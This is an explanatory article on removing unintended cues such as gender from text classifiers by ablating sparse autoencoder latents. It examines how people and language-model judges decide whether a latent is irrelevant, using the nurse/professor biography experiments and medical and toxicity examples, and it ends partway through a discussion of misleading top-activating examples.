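# How reliable are human and language-model judgments that a dictionary feature is irrelevant to a task?

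## Removing unintended cues from a classifier, and the judgment it depends on

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a few categories. For example, it might sort biographies by the profession of the person they describe. Engineers often build a classifier by running texts through a language model, collecting the numbers the model computes internally, and fitting a simple rule to those numbers from labelled examples. The rule draws on anything in the numbers that predicts the label. This can include an attribute the makers did not want it to use, such as the person's gender when the task is to name their profession. Such an attribute is an unintended cue, though much of the literature uses the terms "spurious feature" or "spurious correlation".

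Researchers can remove unintended cues from inside the model. They break the model's internal numbers down into thousands of small units and pick out the ones with the largest effect on the classifier. A person or another language model then judges whether each unit is relevant to the task, and the researchers switch off those judged irrelevant. This relevance judgment is the only part of the method that distinguishes wanted attributes from unwanted ones.

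### Sparse autoencoders, latents and ablation

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). People find many neurons, the single entries in these vectors, hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of units from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The neurons that mattered most to a biography classifier averaged 36.0, while the most important units that a sparse autoencoder derived from the activations averaged 81.5.

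A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In symbols:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation vector on one token. Each vᵢ is a direction of length one that is the same for every text. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present on this token, and it is zero for most directions. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce. A direction and its activation together form one unit of the dictionary, called a latent or, by many authors, a feature.

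The SAE's training loss has two competing terms. One penalises the distance between x and its reconstruction, and the other penalises the sum of the absolute activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues gave each dictionary 64 times as many latents as x has entries. In the SAEs they trained on the model's residual stream (the running total that every layer reads and adds to), between 54 and 108 latents were active on an average token. Neither term requires a latent to correspond to something a person can name. In practice latents often do, firing on female pronouns or hospital vocabulary, for example, but this holds better for some latents than for others.

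To ablate a latent is to set its activation to zero and leave everything else alone, so that the model continues its computation with

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

If a latent has activation 3 on the word "she", ablation subtracts three times its direction there. Nothing changes on tokens where the latent is inactive. Some researchers set the activation to its average value instead of zero. In either case they should keep the error term, which is the difference between x and its reconstruction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that replacing x with the edited reconstruction would also discard the error, mixing the effect of the edit with the effect of a bad reconstruction. But when the error is kept, ablation can't remove any part of a cue that lies in it. The error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of x in the dictionaries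 of Marks and colleagues.

### Nurses and professors

The standard test case is the dataset from *Bias in Bios*. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) extracted 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations from a public crawl of the web, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The first sentence of each biography names the person's occupation, and the classifier must predict it from the rest. For example, it should predict "nurse" from "She graduated from Lehigh University" and a line about experience in patient support.

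De-Arteaga and colleagues tried a simple remedy for gender bias, deleting first names and gendered pronouns before training. Their classifiers had identified an occupation more reliably for people of its majority gender, and the deletion narrowed this gap but did not close it. For the simplest classifier, which registers only which words occur, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in the occupation fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Other words also indicate gender, and nobody has a complete list of them. This is a good reason to look for the cue in the model's activations, where a single latent may respond to many such words.

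Marks and colleagues studied the hardest version of the problem. They kept two occupations and trained on an ambiguous set that contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in that set, so a rule that uses only gender makes no mistakes. They then tested on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

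The balanced set shows whether the classifier learned to predict by profession or by gender. The two rules agree on half of the set, the male professors and female nurses. On the other half, every prediction is right about one attribute and wrong about the other, so the accuracies for profession and gender can add up to at most 150%. The classifier, a linear rule fitted to Pythia-70M activations averaged over each biography, matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4%. These add up to 149.3%, which means the classifier was almost always right where the rules agreed. Where they conflicted, its predictions matched gender in about three-quarters of cases.

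Intuition is a poor guide to which attribute a classifier picks up, though, so this has to be tested. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, and found that the classifier relied mostly on profession (86% accuracy for profession on balanced data, 64% for gender). With a large training batch, the gender signal almost vanished. To get a strong effect from ablation on this model, they had to reverse the task, making gender the target and profession the attribute to remove. The profession latents, which had been relevant to the original task, became irrelevant because the experimenters had changed the target.

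### SHIFT step by step

Marks and colleagues named their procedure SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts from a trained classifier, its training data and SAEs for the underlying model, and has four steps.

1. Find the latents that affect the classifier. For each latent, the researchers estimate how much the classifier's error on its own training examples would change if they set the latent to zero. They keep the latents whose effect exceeds a threshold. In the biography experiment 67 remained.
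2. Inspect each remaining latent and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues did this by hand and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents in the language model, leaving the classifier's own weights as they are.
4. If necessary, retrain. Ablation may have damaged the intended signal along with the cue, and fitting the linear rule again, on the same ambiguous data, can restore some of the loss.

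The first step estimates the effect of ablating each latent, because measuring every effect directly would take a separate run of the model for each latent. The gradient gives the slope of the error with respect to many latents at once, and multiplying each slope by the distance from the latent's current activation to zero estimates the effect. This linear estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues took slopes at ten points between the current activation and zero. They summed the effects over all the tokens of each biography and averaged over biographies. Accuracy for profession on the balanced set rose to 88.5% after the third step, before any retraining.

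Most other methods for removing a cue require what Marks and colleagues call disambiguating data, meaning labelled examples in which the cue predicts the label less well than the intended attribute does, such as a few female professors and male nurses. These examples are not always available. If the examples of each class come from a different source, every quirk of the source predicts the class. Marks and colleagues also mention language models trained on human feedback, where the overseer's approval and good behaviour may predict the reward equally well. SHIFT requires no labels for the cue, and nobody has to suspect gender beforehand, because a judge who sees a latent that fires on "she" can recognise the problem then.

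Label-informed selection, by contrast, does not need a judge. Researchers rank latents by their effect on predicting the unintended cue and ablate the highest-ranked ones. Marks and colleagues ran this as a reference, removing the 55 latents most involved in predicting gender on the balanced set. However, the method requires researchers to know already that gender is the unintended cue and to have labels for it.

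Doing without labels makes the judge's mistakes hard to detect. A classifier that relies on gender fits the ambiguous set as well as one that relies on profession, so nothing in the training data would show that the judge had removed the wrong latents. Someone with no other data therefore has to trust the judge.

Looking for something nobody has specified yet is also the use of SAEs that the field currently defends best. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies up to October 2026, advise starting with an ordinary supervised classifier when the target is known. They find SAEs more compelling where a reusable vocabulary of latents allows discovery. Researchers still dispute the foundations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that many latents recur across dictionaries of very different sizes, contrary to the common view that they are unstable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable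 Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that the dictionary may be unnecessary, because short descriptions of plain neurons in a recent large model let a judge distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In 2024, Marks and colleagues had abandoned a neuron-based version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. If the newer result carries over, judges could assess neurons instead of latents, but they would still have to decide whether each one is relevant to the task.

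Progress is also hard to measure reliably. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is a benchmark that adapts SHIFT to score SAEs, usually replacing the judge with label-informed selection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that at a standard setting the score fell during training for two of the four SAEs he followed, and he recommends against using SCR to compare SAEs. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, from November 2026, still uses it.

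### Which latents reach the judge

A dictionary holds far too many latents for anyone to read. The judge sees a shortlist, made up of the latents with the largest estimated effect on the classifier. Karvonen and colleagues compute that effect with a formula simple enough to work through by hand:

score = (dₐ · P) × (mean activation on positive inputs − mean activation on negative inputs)

The vector dₐ is the latent's direction, written vᵢ above, and P holds the weights of the linear classifier. The classifier takes the dot product of the activation vector and P, and with nurses as the positive class, a high total means "nurse". A latent adds its activation times dₐ · P to that total. The score is the latent's contribution to the difference between the average totals for nurses and professors. This is exact if the classifier takes its input from the same layer that the SAE decomposes. For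 other layers, researchers use gradients instead.

Two invented latents illustrate the score. The first fires on "she" and "her". Its product with the classifier's weights is 0.5, and its mean activation is 2.4 on the biographies of nurses and 0.4 on those of professors, all of whom are men in the ambiguous set. Its score is 0.5 × (2.4 − 0.4) = 1.0. The second fires on commas. It has a larger product with the weights, 0.9, and higher mean activations, 3.1 and 3.0, but its score is only 0.9 × (3.1 − 3.0) = 0.09. Karvonen and colleagues use the difference of the means to filter out latents that fire all the time and equally on both classes.

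Now suppose a third latent fires on "ward" and "patient" and has the same numbers as the pronoun latent, so it also scores 1.0. The formula measures influence on the classifier, and in the ambiguous set a gender latent and a profession latent can have the same influence, so only the judge can tell them apart.

Karvonen and colleagues rank the latents by the absolute value of the score and keep the top N. They describe how to choose N as an open problem. In practice, they raised N until different SAEs gave clearly different results, and larger models needed a larger N. Nobody judges the latents below this cutoff, so they stay in the model by default.

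This matters most when the cue is spread across many latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a dictionary distributes one concept over several latents. For example, forty latents might each respond to a handful of women's first names and score 0.05. Together they would contribute 2.0, twice as much as the pronoun latent, but with a cut at 0.1 the judge would see none of them. The judge could then get every decision right and still leave the classifier with much of its bias.

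### What the judge sees, and the two errors

For each latent on the shortlist, the judge usually gets two kinds of evidence. The first is a set of top-activating examples, the passages from a corpus on which the latent fires most strongly, with the responsible tokens highlighted. The second is a list of tokens that the latent promotes, meaning tokens the model is more likely to output next when the latent is active. Marks and colleagues obtained this list by ablating the latent and recording which tokens changed most in probability. Karvonen and colleagues computed it directly from the latent's direction and the model's output weights, and gave their automated judge five passages and five promoted tokens per latent.

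Two latents from the biography experiment illustrate this judgment. One fired on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". Marks and colleagues concluded that it probably served the gender cue, and ablated it. They kept another that fired on nursing-related words, such as "RN" and "nurse". Both cases are easy, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. The passages came from The Pile, a general collection of text, and the promoted tokens concern next-word prediction, whereas the classifier reads biographies and names a profession. The judge therefore has to infer what a latent contributes to the classifier from what it does elsewhere.

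A judge can make two kinds of error. A false removal ablates a latent that is relevant to the task, as would have happened if Marks and colleagues had ablated the one for "RN" and "nurse". This lowers accuracy on the intended task unless other latents carry the same information. A false retention keeps a latent that carries the unintended cue, such as the one that promotes "husband", and so leaves the classifier with some of the bias that ablation was meant to remove.

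After a false removal, retraining can recover part of the loss by shifting weight onto other latents that still carry information about profession. It does not help after a false retention and may do harm, because the retraining data are the same ambiguous biographies, where gender still predicts the label perfectly. The new fit can therefore put even more weight on any gender latent the judge has left in.

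## Deciding what counts as irrelevant, and when a correlated attribute is legitimate

False removal and false retention are only errors if there is a right answer about which latents are relevant. Two judges can interpret a latent the same way and still disagree about whether it is relevant. Suppose both conclude that the latent promoting "husband" and "née" tracks gender. One ablates it because being a woman is not part of being a nurse, while the other keeps it because most nurses are women and the latent will keep helping the classifier after release. Reading more passages would not settle this, because they disagree about what "irrelevant" means.

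Researchers use that word, and the related word "spurious", just as loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded the reasons given for objecting to a correlation. The most common reason was that the correlation does not generalise to new data (44% of papers). Others were that it is not relevant to the task (36%), that it does harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). Many papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 papers (4%) used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a common cause rather than from one variable affecting the other.

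Often the reasons for calling a feature irrelevant all apply at once. Bell and Wang discuss a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that instead learned to use a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, no doctor would use it, the correlation can break at a new hospital, and the errors could hurt patients, so a judge would be right to remove it for any of these reasons. Gender in biographies is harder because the reasons do not all support the same decision.

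### Four criteria

A is the attribute that a latent encodes, and Y is the true label. Four criteria cover most of what people mean when they call A irrelevant.

1. Semantic: A has no connection in meaning to the task.
2. Causal: changing A and nothing else would leave the true label as it is. In symbols, Y(a) = Y(a′) for every text and every two values a and a′, where Y(a) is the label the text would have if A were a.
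3. Stability: the relation between A and Y in the training data will not hold where people use the classifier, so P(Y | A) differs between the two.
4. Policy: a law or an organisation's own rules forbid using A for this decision, however well it predicts.

A judge can apply the semantic criterion just by reading passages. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a latent is unintended if its meaning is clear and a language model does not rate it a definite "Yes" for relevance. It is hard to decide how broadly to define the task. The word "hospital", for example, is connected with nursing, but also with surgeons, porters and patients. An attribute can also belong to the definition of a class and still mislead. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier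 and Chaudhari, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts "cow" because an animal has four legs.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) discusses the strict position that every simple correlation between a single input feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious. A judge who held this position would have to ablate the latent for "RN" and "nurse" as well as the pronoun latents. SHIFT only makes sense if a latent can be legitimate evidence for a label without determining it alone.

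The causal criterion replaces the intuition about meaning with a thought experiment. If we rewrite a nurse's biography to describe a man, changing only the name and pronouns, the person is still a nurse, so gender is irrelevant. If we instead replace the nursing licence and ward shifts with a doctorate and a lecture course, the person is no longer a nurse, so those attributes are relevant.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, use an average form of this criterion. For an attribute and a label that each take the values 0 and 1, the causal effect is

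TE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))

where "do" means that somebody sets the attribute, as opposed to finding it that way. A spurious attribute has an effect of zero. The average is a weaker condition than the one in the list, because effects on individual texts can cancel. If changing A turned ten labels from 0 to 1 and ten others from 1 to 0, the average effect would be zero although A mattered in twenty cases.

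The answer also depends on what the judge imagines changing. A person's gender can influence which career they enter, so somebody who had been born a man might never have become a nurse. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates an attribute such as gender from its proxies, such as a name or visual features. An experimenter can change the name on a document but not a person's gender, so the workable version of the criterion for a text classifier is about editing the text.

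It is easy to confuse this criterion with a related condition on the classifier. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to a cue Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

where X(z) is the text as it would have been with the cue set to z. Here the classifier's output must stay the same, whereas in the causal criterion it is the true label that stays the same. A judge uses the criterion to choose what to remove, and invariance is what a successful removal achieves. Ordinary data cannot confirm it, because each person comes with one biography and not with a second version in which only the gender differs.

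### Where the criteria disagree

The stability criterion can lead to a different conclusion about gender. Suppose that a classifier will process biographies of equal numbers of nurses and professors, and that 90% of the nurses and 45% of the professors are women (invented figures). The probability that a biography describes a nurse is then 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45), or 67%, if its subject is a woman, and 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.55), or 15%, if its subject is a man. A rule that used only gender would be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 100% in the ambiguous training set. Because the correlation is weaker but still present, a judge who cared only about accuracy in use would want the classifier to rely less on gender but still use it.

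To apply this criterion, the judge has to know where people will use the classifier. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely name the data to which a correlation should generalise, and no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. Formal definitions have the same gap. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Gender predicts the label perfectly in the ambiguous set, so "non-predictive" must refer to some other data, which the person applying the definition has to specify.

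But causal and stability judgments are connected. Veitch and colleagues describe two ways a label and a cue can become associated without either affecting the other. The first is a common cause. If books get more positive reviews than clothes, and book buyers also click "helpful" more often, positive sentiment will predict helpfulness. The second is selection. A film dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews, and if only excellent horror films get that many, horror will predict a high rating. The ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses is an extreme case of selection, since the experimenters discarded everyone else. Both kinds of association can change from one dataset to the next even when the process that produces the texts stays the same.

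Veitch and colleagues proved a result about such changes for cases where the label shapes the text, as an occupation shapes a biography. If only the non-causal association changes and each label stays as frequent as before, the invariant classifier with the lowest error on the training data also has the lowest error of any invariant classifier on the new data. This is a good practical argument for the causal criterion, because choosing that classifier requires no examples from the new setting. The result doesn't show that an invariant classifier is more accurate than one that uses gender. In a country where nine nurses in ten are women, the classifier that uses gender may well be more accurate.

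The policy criterion then matters most, because it can exclude an attribute that is both stable and useful. It can also apply where little harm is likely. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to recognise blond hair tend to use gender. Researchers call this spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that it causes much representational harm.

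A ban on using gender does not specify which correlates of gender it also covers. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A resolving variable is one that gender influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is department choice in graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a lower share of women than of men overall because women applied to more competitive departments, although women did slightly better within departments. Anyone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable will not count the overall gap as discrimination. A proxy is a variable that gender influences and that should not affect the decision, such as a first name.

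They also describe two default attitudes. On the sceptical view, every path from gender to the decision is a problem unless it runs through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. The choice matters for latents that nobody thought to list, such as one that fires on "women's health". This latent represents a field of work, and it is probably more active in biographies of women. A sceptical judge ablates it unless someone has declared fields of work to be resolving, while a benevolent judge keeps it unless someone has declared it a proxy.

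Statistics cannot replace this decision. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, even after someone has named the resolving variables, no criterion computed from the joint distribution of attribute, features and label can in general determine whether an optimal predictor is free of unaccepted influence. This is because two different causal structures can produce the same distribution. A balanced test set can show that a classifier's errors differ between men and women, but someone still has to judge whether the way gender affected them is acceptable.

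### Two questions to put to a judge

In SHIFT, a judge decides whether a latent is irrelevant to the task. The judge could instead decide whether it encodes a named cue, such as gender. This doesn't require a view about which attributes are relevant to nursing, and it leaves two judges less room to disagree. But someone must already know the cue, and SHIFT is attractive mainly because it doesn't require that knowledge.

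For many latents, both questions lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when a latent carries neither attribute or both, as these invented examples show.

| Latent fires on | "Is it irrelevant to naming the profession?" | "Does it encode gender?" |
|---|---|---|
| "RN", "nurse" | No: keep | No: keep |
| "she", "her" | Yes: ablate | Yes: ablate |
| Commas and line breaks | Yes: ablate | No: keep |
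| "nurse", mostly near "she" | No: keep | Yes: ablate |

The punctuation latent may be harmless, or it may itself be a cue. If most of the professors' biographies came from university websites with a house style, line breaks could predict "professor" in the training data but not elsewhere. A judge looking only for gender would leave the punctuation latent in place.

Karvonen and colleagues gave their language-model judge a list that named the wanted concepts as well as the unwanted one, and the judge scored from 0 to 4 how strongly a latent related to each. In one worked example from the prompt, a latent for television and radio scores 4 for "filmmaker" and 0 for gender, professor, nurse and four other occupations. For their version of SHIFT, they then selected latents to ablate that scored as unrelated to the desired concept. Under that rule, someone separating nurses from professors would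 ablate the television and radio latent because it is unrelated to both jobs, whereas someone looking only for gender latents to ablate would keep it.

The scores for both concepts come from one reading of the evidence, so asking both questions takes little extra work. The latents worth discussing are those on which the answers conflict.

### The same latent in a different task

Whether a latent is irrelevant depends on the task. Karvonen and colleagues showed this on Gemma-2-2B by reversing the task, so that gender was the target and profession was the cue to remove. For nurses and professors, ablating profession latents raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% at best and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. For architects and journalists, gender accuracy rose from 69% to 94% and profession accuracy fell from 80% to 55%.

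On the smaller model, Pythia-70M, they had ablated gender latents in the usual direction. Accuracy for profession rose from 72% to 91% for nurses and professors, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. Accuracy for gender fell to 52% and 53%, close to chance. The procedure was the same on both models and worked in both directions. A latent for nursing vocabulary is an obvious one to keep when the task is to name the profession and to ablate when the task is to name the gender, though its passages and promoted tokens are the same in both cases.

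For this reason, people can reuse a description of a latent across tasks, but not a judgment of its relevance. If a public database recorded that a latent fires on nursing terms, every later project that used the same SAE on similar text could use that entry. An entry that called the latent "irrelevant" would be meaningless unless it named the task.

A judge also can't infer from the data alone which attribute a classifier relies on, since classifiers on the two models relied mainly on different attributes of the same biographies. Cohen and colleagues found something similar in face classifiers. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the training labels, yet the big-nose classifier made little use of the features that indicate a man. The pointed-nose classifier, however, shared features with the smiling classifier, although those labels were only weakly correlated.

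### When the correlated attribute may be legitimate

In medicine, many attributes, such as sex, are relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. For a classifier that flags uterine fibroids (growths in the womb), a latent for sex is relevant in meaning, in its effect on the true label and in its stability. But it is not obvious that sex should affect a classifier's decision about whether a patient in severe pain should get medication.

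Race is a harder case, which Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examined in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* Fibroids and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy) are more common among Black patients, so race is informative about risk. Ahsan and Wallace do not want to remove race from every prediction. Forcing equal rates of positive predictions for all groups could make a model ignore relevant clinical features that are associated with race. But they treat race as irrelevant when the model must judge from one patient's notes whether that patient is at risk, because the model should then reason from the individual history and not from how common the condition is in a population.

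This claim is more about the task than about medicine. A doctor who knew only a patient's race would have some reason to use the difference in prevalence, but a doctor asked what the notes show is doing a different task. A judge can tell which of these tasks the classifier is meant to do only if someone has written it down.

To see whether race affected the answers, Ahsan and Wallace made two copies of each note that differed only in the stated race, which is the edit the causal criterion calls for. They then compared the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" across the two copies. For fibroids, the gap in the larger of their two Gemma models was 0.51 higher when the note described a Black patient, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 1.7. In a set of pain cases, the gap for Black patients was 0.17 higher in the smaller model and 0.20 lower in the larger one. All the differences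 were statistically significant. Any effect of race is an error in the pain cases, because every patient in them should get medication, but in the fibroid cases it is an error only if one accepts the narrow description of the task.

Toxicity detection raises a different problem, because the attribute can be part of the offence. Many abusive comments target minority groups, so words such as "gay" predict toxicity, and Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable. A judge applying the stability criterion would therefore keep a latent for identity terms. But a classifier that uses the correlation also penalises innocent mentions. Bell and Wang cite research in which detection systems rated neutral uses of "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

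Whether an identity term affects a comment's toxicity depends on the rest of the comment. Changing "I am a gay teacher" to "I am a tall teacher" does not change its toxicity, but changing the group named in "those people should not be allowed to teach" may turn an attack on a minority into a complaint about unqualified staff. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish how likely a feature is to be necessary for a label, meaning that changing the feature would change the label, from how likely it is to be sufficient, meaning that adding the feature would produce the label. An identity term is necessary for the toxic label in some hateful comments, but it is never sufficient.

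The word "not" in a film review is a similar case. It affects the sentiment, unlike a word that merely happens to appear in good reviews, but it does not determine the sentiment alone. Joshi and colleagues call a feature non-spurious only if it is sufficient in any context. They concede that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of any feature, which would make every feature spurious. Ablating every latent for identity terms in a toxicity classifier would reduce false alarms, but it risks making the classifier miss hateful comments too. If the dictionary has a latent that fires on identity terms only in hostile sentences, that latent would be a better one to keep.

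Dialect is less ambiguous in principle, since the same insult or compliment can occur in any dialect. Kumar and colleagues use a Twitter dataset in which race, as reflected in dialect, can be correlated with sentiment. In many datasets, people assign the label after reading the text. Kumar and colleagues show that researchers can then estimate an attribute's causal effect on that label if they have examples of how the text changes with the attribute. But if the annotators misread a dialect as hostile, dialect would have a real causal effect on the recorded label and none on the true one. A judge should therefore ask whether the label would change for a competent reader of that dialect, rather than whether it changed for the annotators.

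Length is only sometimes a legitimate attribute. A reward model is a classifier that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, usually so that developers can train a chatbot to give answers like the preferred ones. People may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful detail, or because they look thorough. Veitch and colleagues describe the same structure in product reviews. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which other customers find more helpful. Sentiment affects helpfulness in this case, while the link through book buyers comes only from a common cause. Whether to count either dependence as spurious is, in their words, a "problem-specific judgement".

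To test whether length is relevant to a reward model's task, one can hold an answer's content fixed and change only its length, for example by adding repetition. If the longer answer is no better, length alone is irrelevant, though the detail that often accompanies it is relevant. This suggests keeping a latent that fires on worked examples and ablating one that responds only to position late in a long text. The stability criterion also supports treating length as irrelevant. A chatbot trained against a reward model that favours length will produce longer answers whether or not they contain more detail, so using the reward model in training breaks the correlation between length and detail.

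### Latents that carry both attributes

Unlike the latents discussed so far, one that Ahsan and Wallace found in Gemma-2-2B has several meanings. In hospital discharge summaries it fired on "Black" and "African American", on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour, and also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race explicitly, but the latent's highest activation in each note still separated Black from white patients better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The equivalent latent in the larger model reached 0.72.

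A judge has four options for a latent like this: keep it, ablate it, dampen it, or look for a finer dictionary that splits it. To dampen a latent is to multiply its activation by some number g between 0 and 1:

x′ = x − (1 − g) fᵢ(x) vᵢ

With g = 1 the latent stays as it is, and with g = 0 this is ordinary ablation.

A hypothetical example shows what each option does. Suppose a latent fires on "nurse", but mostly near female pronouns. Its mean activation is 4 on biographies of female nurses, 1 on those of male nurses and 0 on those of professors, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the classifier's weights. The table gives the latent's average contribution to the classifier's total for "nurse".

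| Option | Female nurses | Male nurses | Difference due to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dampen by half | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split, then ablate the gendered part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Dampening is a compromise because it reduces the wanted and unwanted signals in the same proportion. The last row assumes that a finer dictionary has one latent that fires equally on all nurses, with an activation of 1, and another that adds 3 for women only. That would be the best outcome, but SAE training doesn't ensure that a latent splits along the distinction the judge cares about. Splitting also produces smaller pieces, some of which may fall below the shortlist cutoff.

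Kumar and colleagues argue for graded treatment on other grounds. Methods that sort attributes into spurious and legitimate impose the wrong constraint whenever they sort one incorrectly. Their own method trains the classifier so that each attribute affects its output about as much as it affects the label. In the simplified linear version, the penalty on an attribute is 1/|TE|, where TE is its estimated effect on the label, so an effect of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2 and an effect of 0.05 gives a penalty of 20. They prove for a simple case that the method selects the right classifier as long as the estimated effects are in the right order, even if their values are wrong. The method requires labels for every attribute during training, which a user of SHIFT doesn't have. But the argument also applies to a judge who is unsure about a latent and could dampen it instead of keeping or removing it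 entirely.

Ablating the pronoun latent while keeping the mixed one could also remove a way to cancel the pronouns' remaining influence. Kilbertus and colleagues consider a classifier λ_P P + λ_X X, in which P is a proxy and X is a feature that rises by β for each unit of P. Removing P leaves its influence through X, with strength λ_X β, whereas keeping P with a weight of −λ_X β cancels that influence exactly. Here, P could be the pronouns and X the mixed latent. But whoever sets the weight has to know β, and training on the ambiguous set does not reward the classifier for learning it.

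Ablating a mixed latent can look very effective in a simple test. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. Ablating that latent lowered the share of invented patients who were Black from 88% to 46% for cocaine abuse, from 85% to 52% for gestational hypertension, and, on the larger model, from 99% to 73% for fibroids. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the shares less, to 64%, 71% and 84% respectively. Lowering the share is an improvement only until it reaches the true proportion of patients with the condition who are Black, which differs between cocaine abuse and fibroids.

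The same approach achieved very little on the patient notes. Ahsan and Wallace ablated every latent they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap of 0.51 for fibroids shrank by 0.05, and in three of the five tests the gap did not change. They suggest that in realistic notes the models spread race over many latents and entangle it with clinical concepts. If so, a judge would have to decide whether each clinical latent is a proxy for race, and ablating the proxies could make the diagnosis less accurate.

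### A written criterion

Writing down the task, the setting and the policy can settle most of these disagreements before anyone looks at a latent. A criterion for the biography classifier might read as follows.

> The task is to name a person's occupation from a biography, for a directory that covers many websites. Keep a latent if it responds to what the person does, has studied or has produced, even in fields that attract more women than men. Ablate it if an editor could change what it responds to without altering any statement about the work, and a competent reader would still name the same occupation. Ablate latents for gender and its markers, such as names, pronouns and family roles, even if they predict well, because company policy excludes gender. Ablate latents for website text that isn't about the person. If a latent responds to work and gender together, ablate it when another latent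 on the list covers the same work without gender. Otherwise, mark it as mixed and look for a finer dictionary. If you find no pattern, keep the latent and mark it as unclear.

Applied to six invented latents, it gives these decisions.

| Latent fires on | Describes the work? | Marks gender? | Likely to hold on other websites? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "RN", "nurse", "triage" | Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
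| Women's first names | No | Yes | In part | Ablate |
| "midwifery", "women's health" | Yes | Only by correlation | Yes | Keep |
| "book an appointment", "view full profile" | No | No | No | Ablate |
| "nurse", mostly near "she" | Yes | Yes | In part | Ablate, because the "RN" latent covers nursing |
| Passages with no common pattern | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Keep and mark as unclear |

Two of these decisions depend on a single clause. Without the words about fields that attract more women, a sceptical judge could ablate the midwifery latent as a sign of gender. The decision in the last row could also be reversed. Wu and colleagues count a latent as unintended only if its meaning is clear, so they would keep this latent. Karvonen and colleagues told their judge to score a latent with no coherent description as unrelated to every concept, so a rule of ablating whatever is unrelated to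 the profession would remove it.

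## How top-activating examples mislead, and what to show instead

Even with a written criterion for handling latents that respond to gender, a judge still has to find out what each latent responds to. The usual evidence is a short list of top-activating examples. A latent may fire on many thousands of passages, so ten would be a small sample even if drawn at random, and picking the strongest ten also biases it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that researchers too often assume, without checking, that such examples represent a unit's usual behaviour. This assumption can fail in ways that lead a judge to remove latents the task needs or keep latents that carry the cue.

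### One neuron, three meanings

The passages a judge sees depend on the corpus they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a given neuron in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most strongly.

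In the Quora data, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A judge who saw only one of these lists would have had a clear interpretation of the neuron, which the other two lists would have contradicted.

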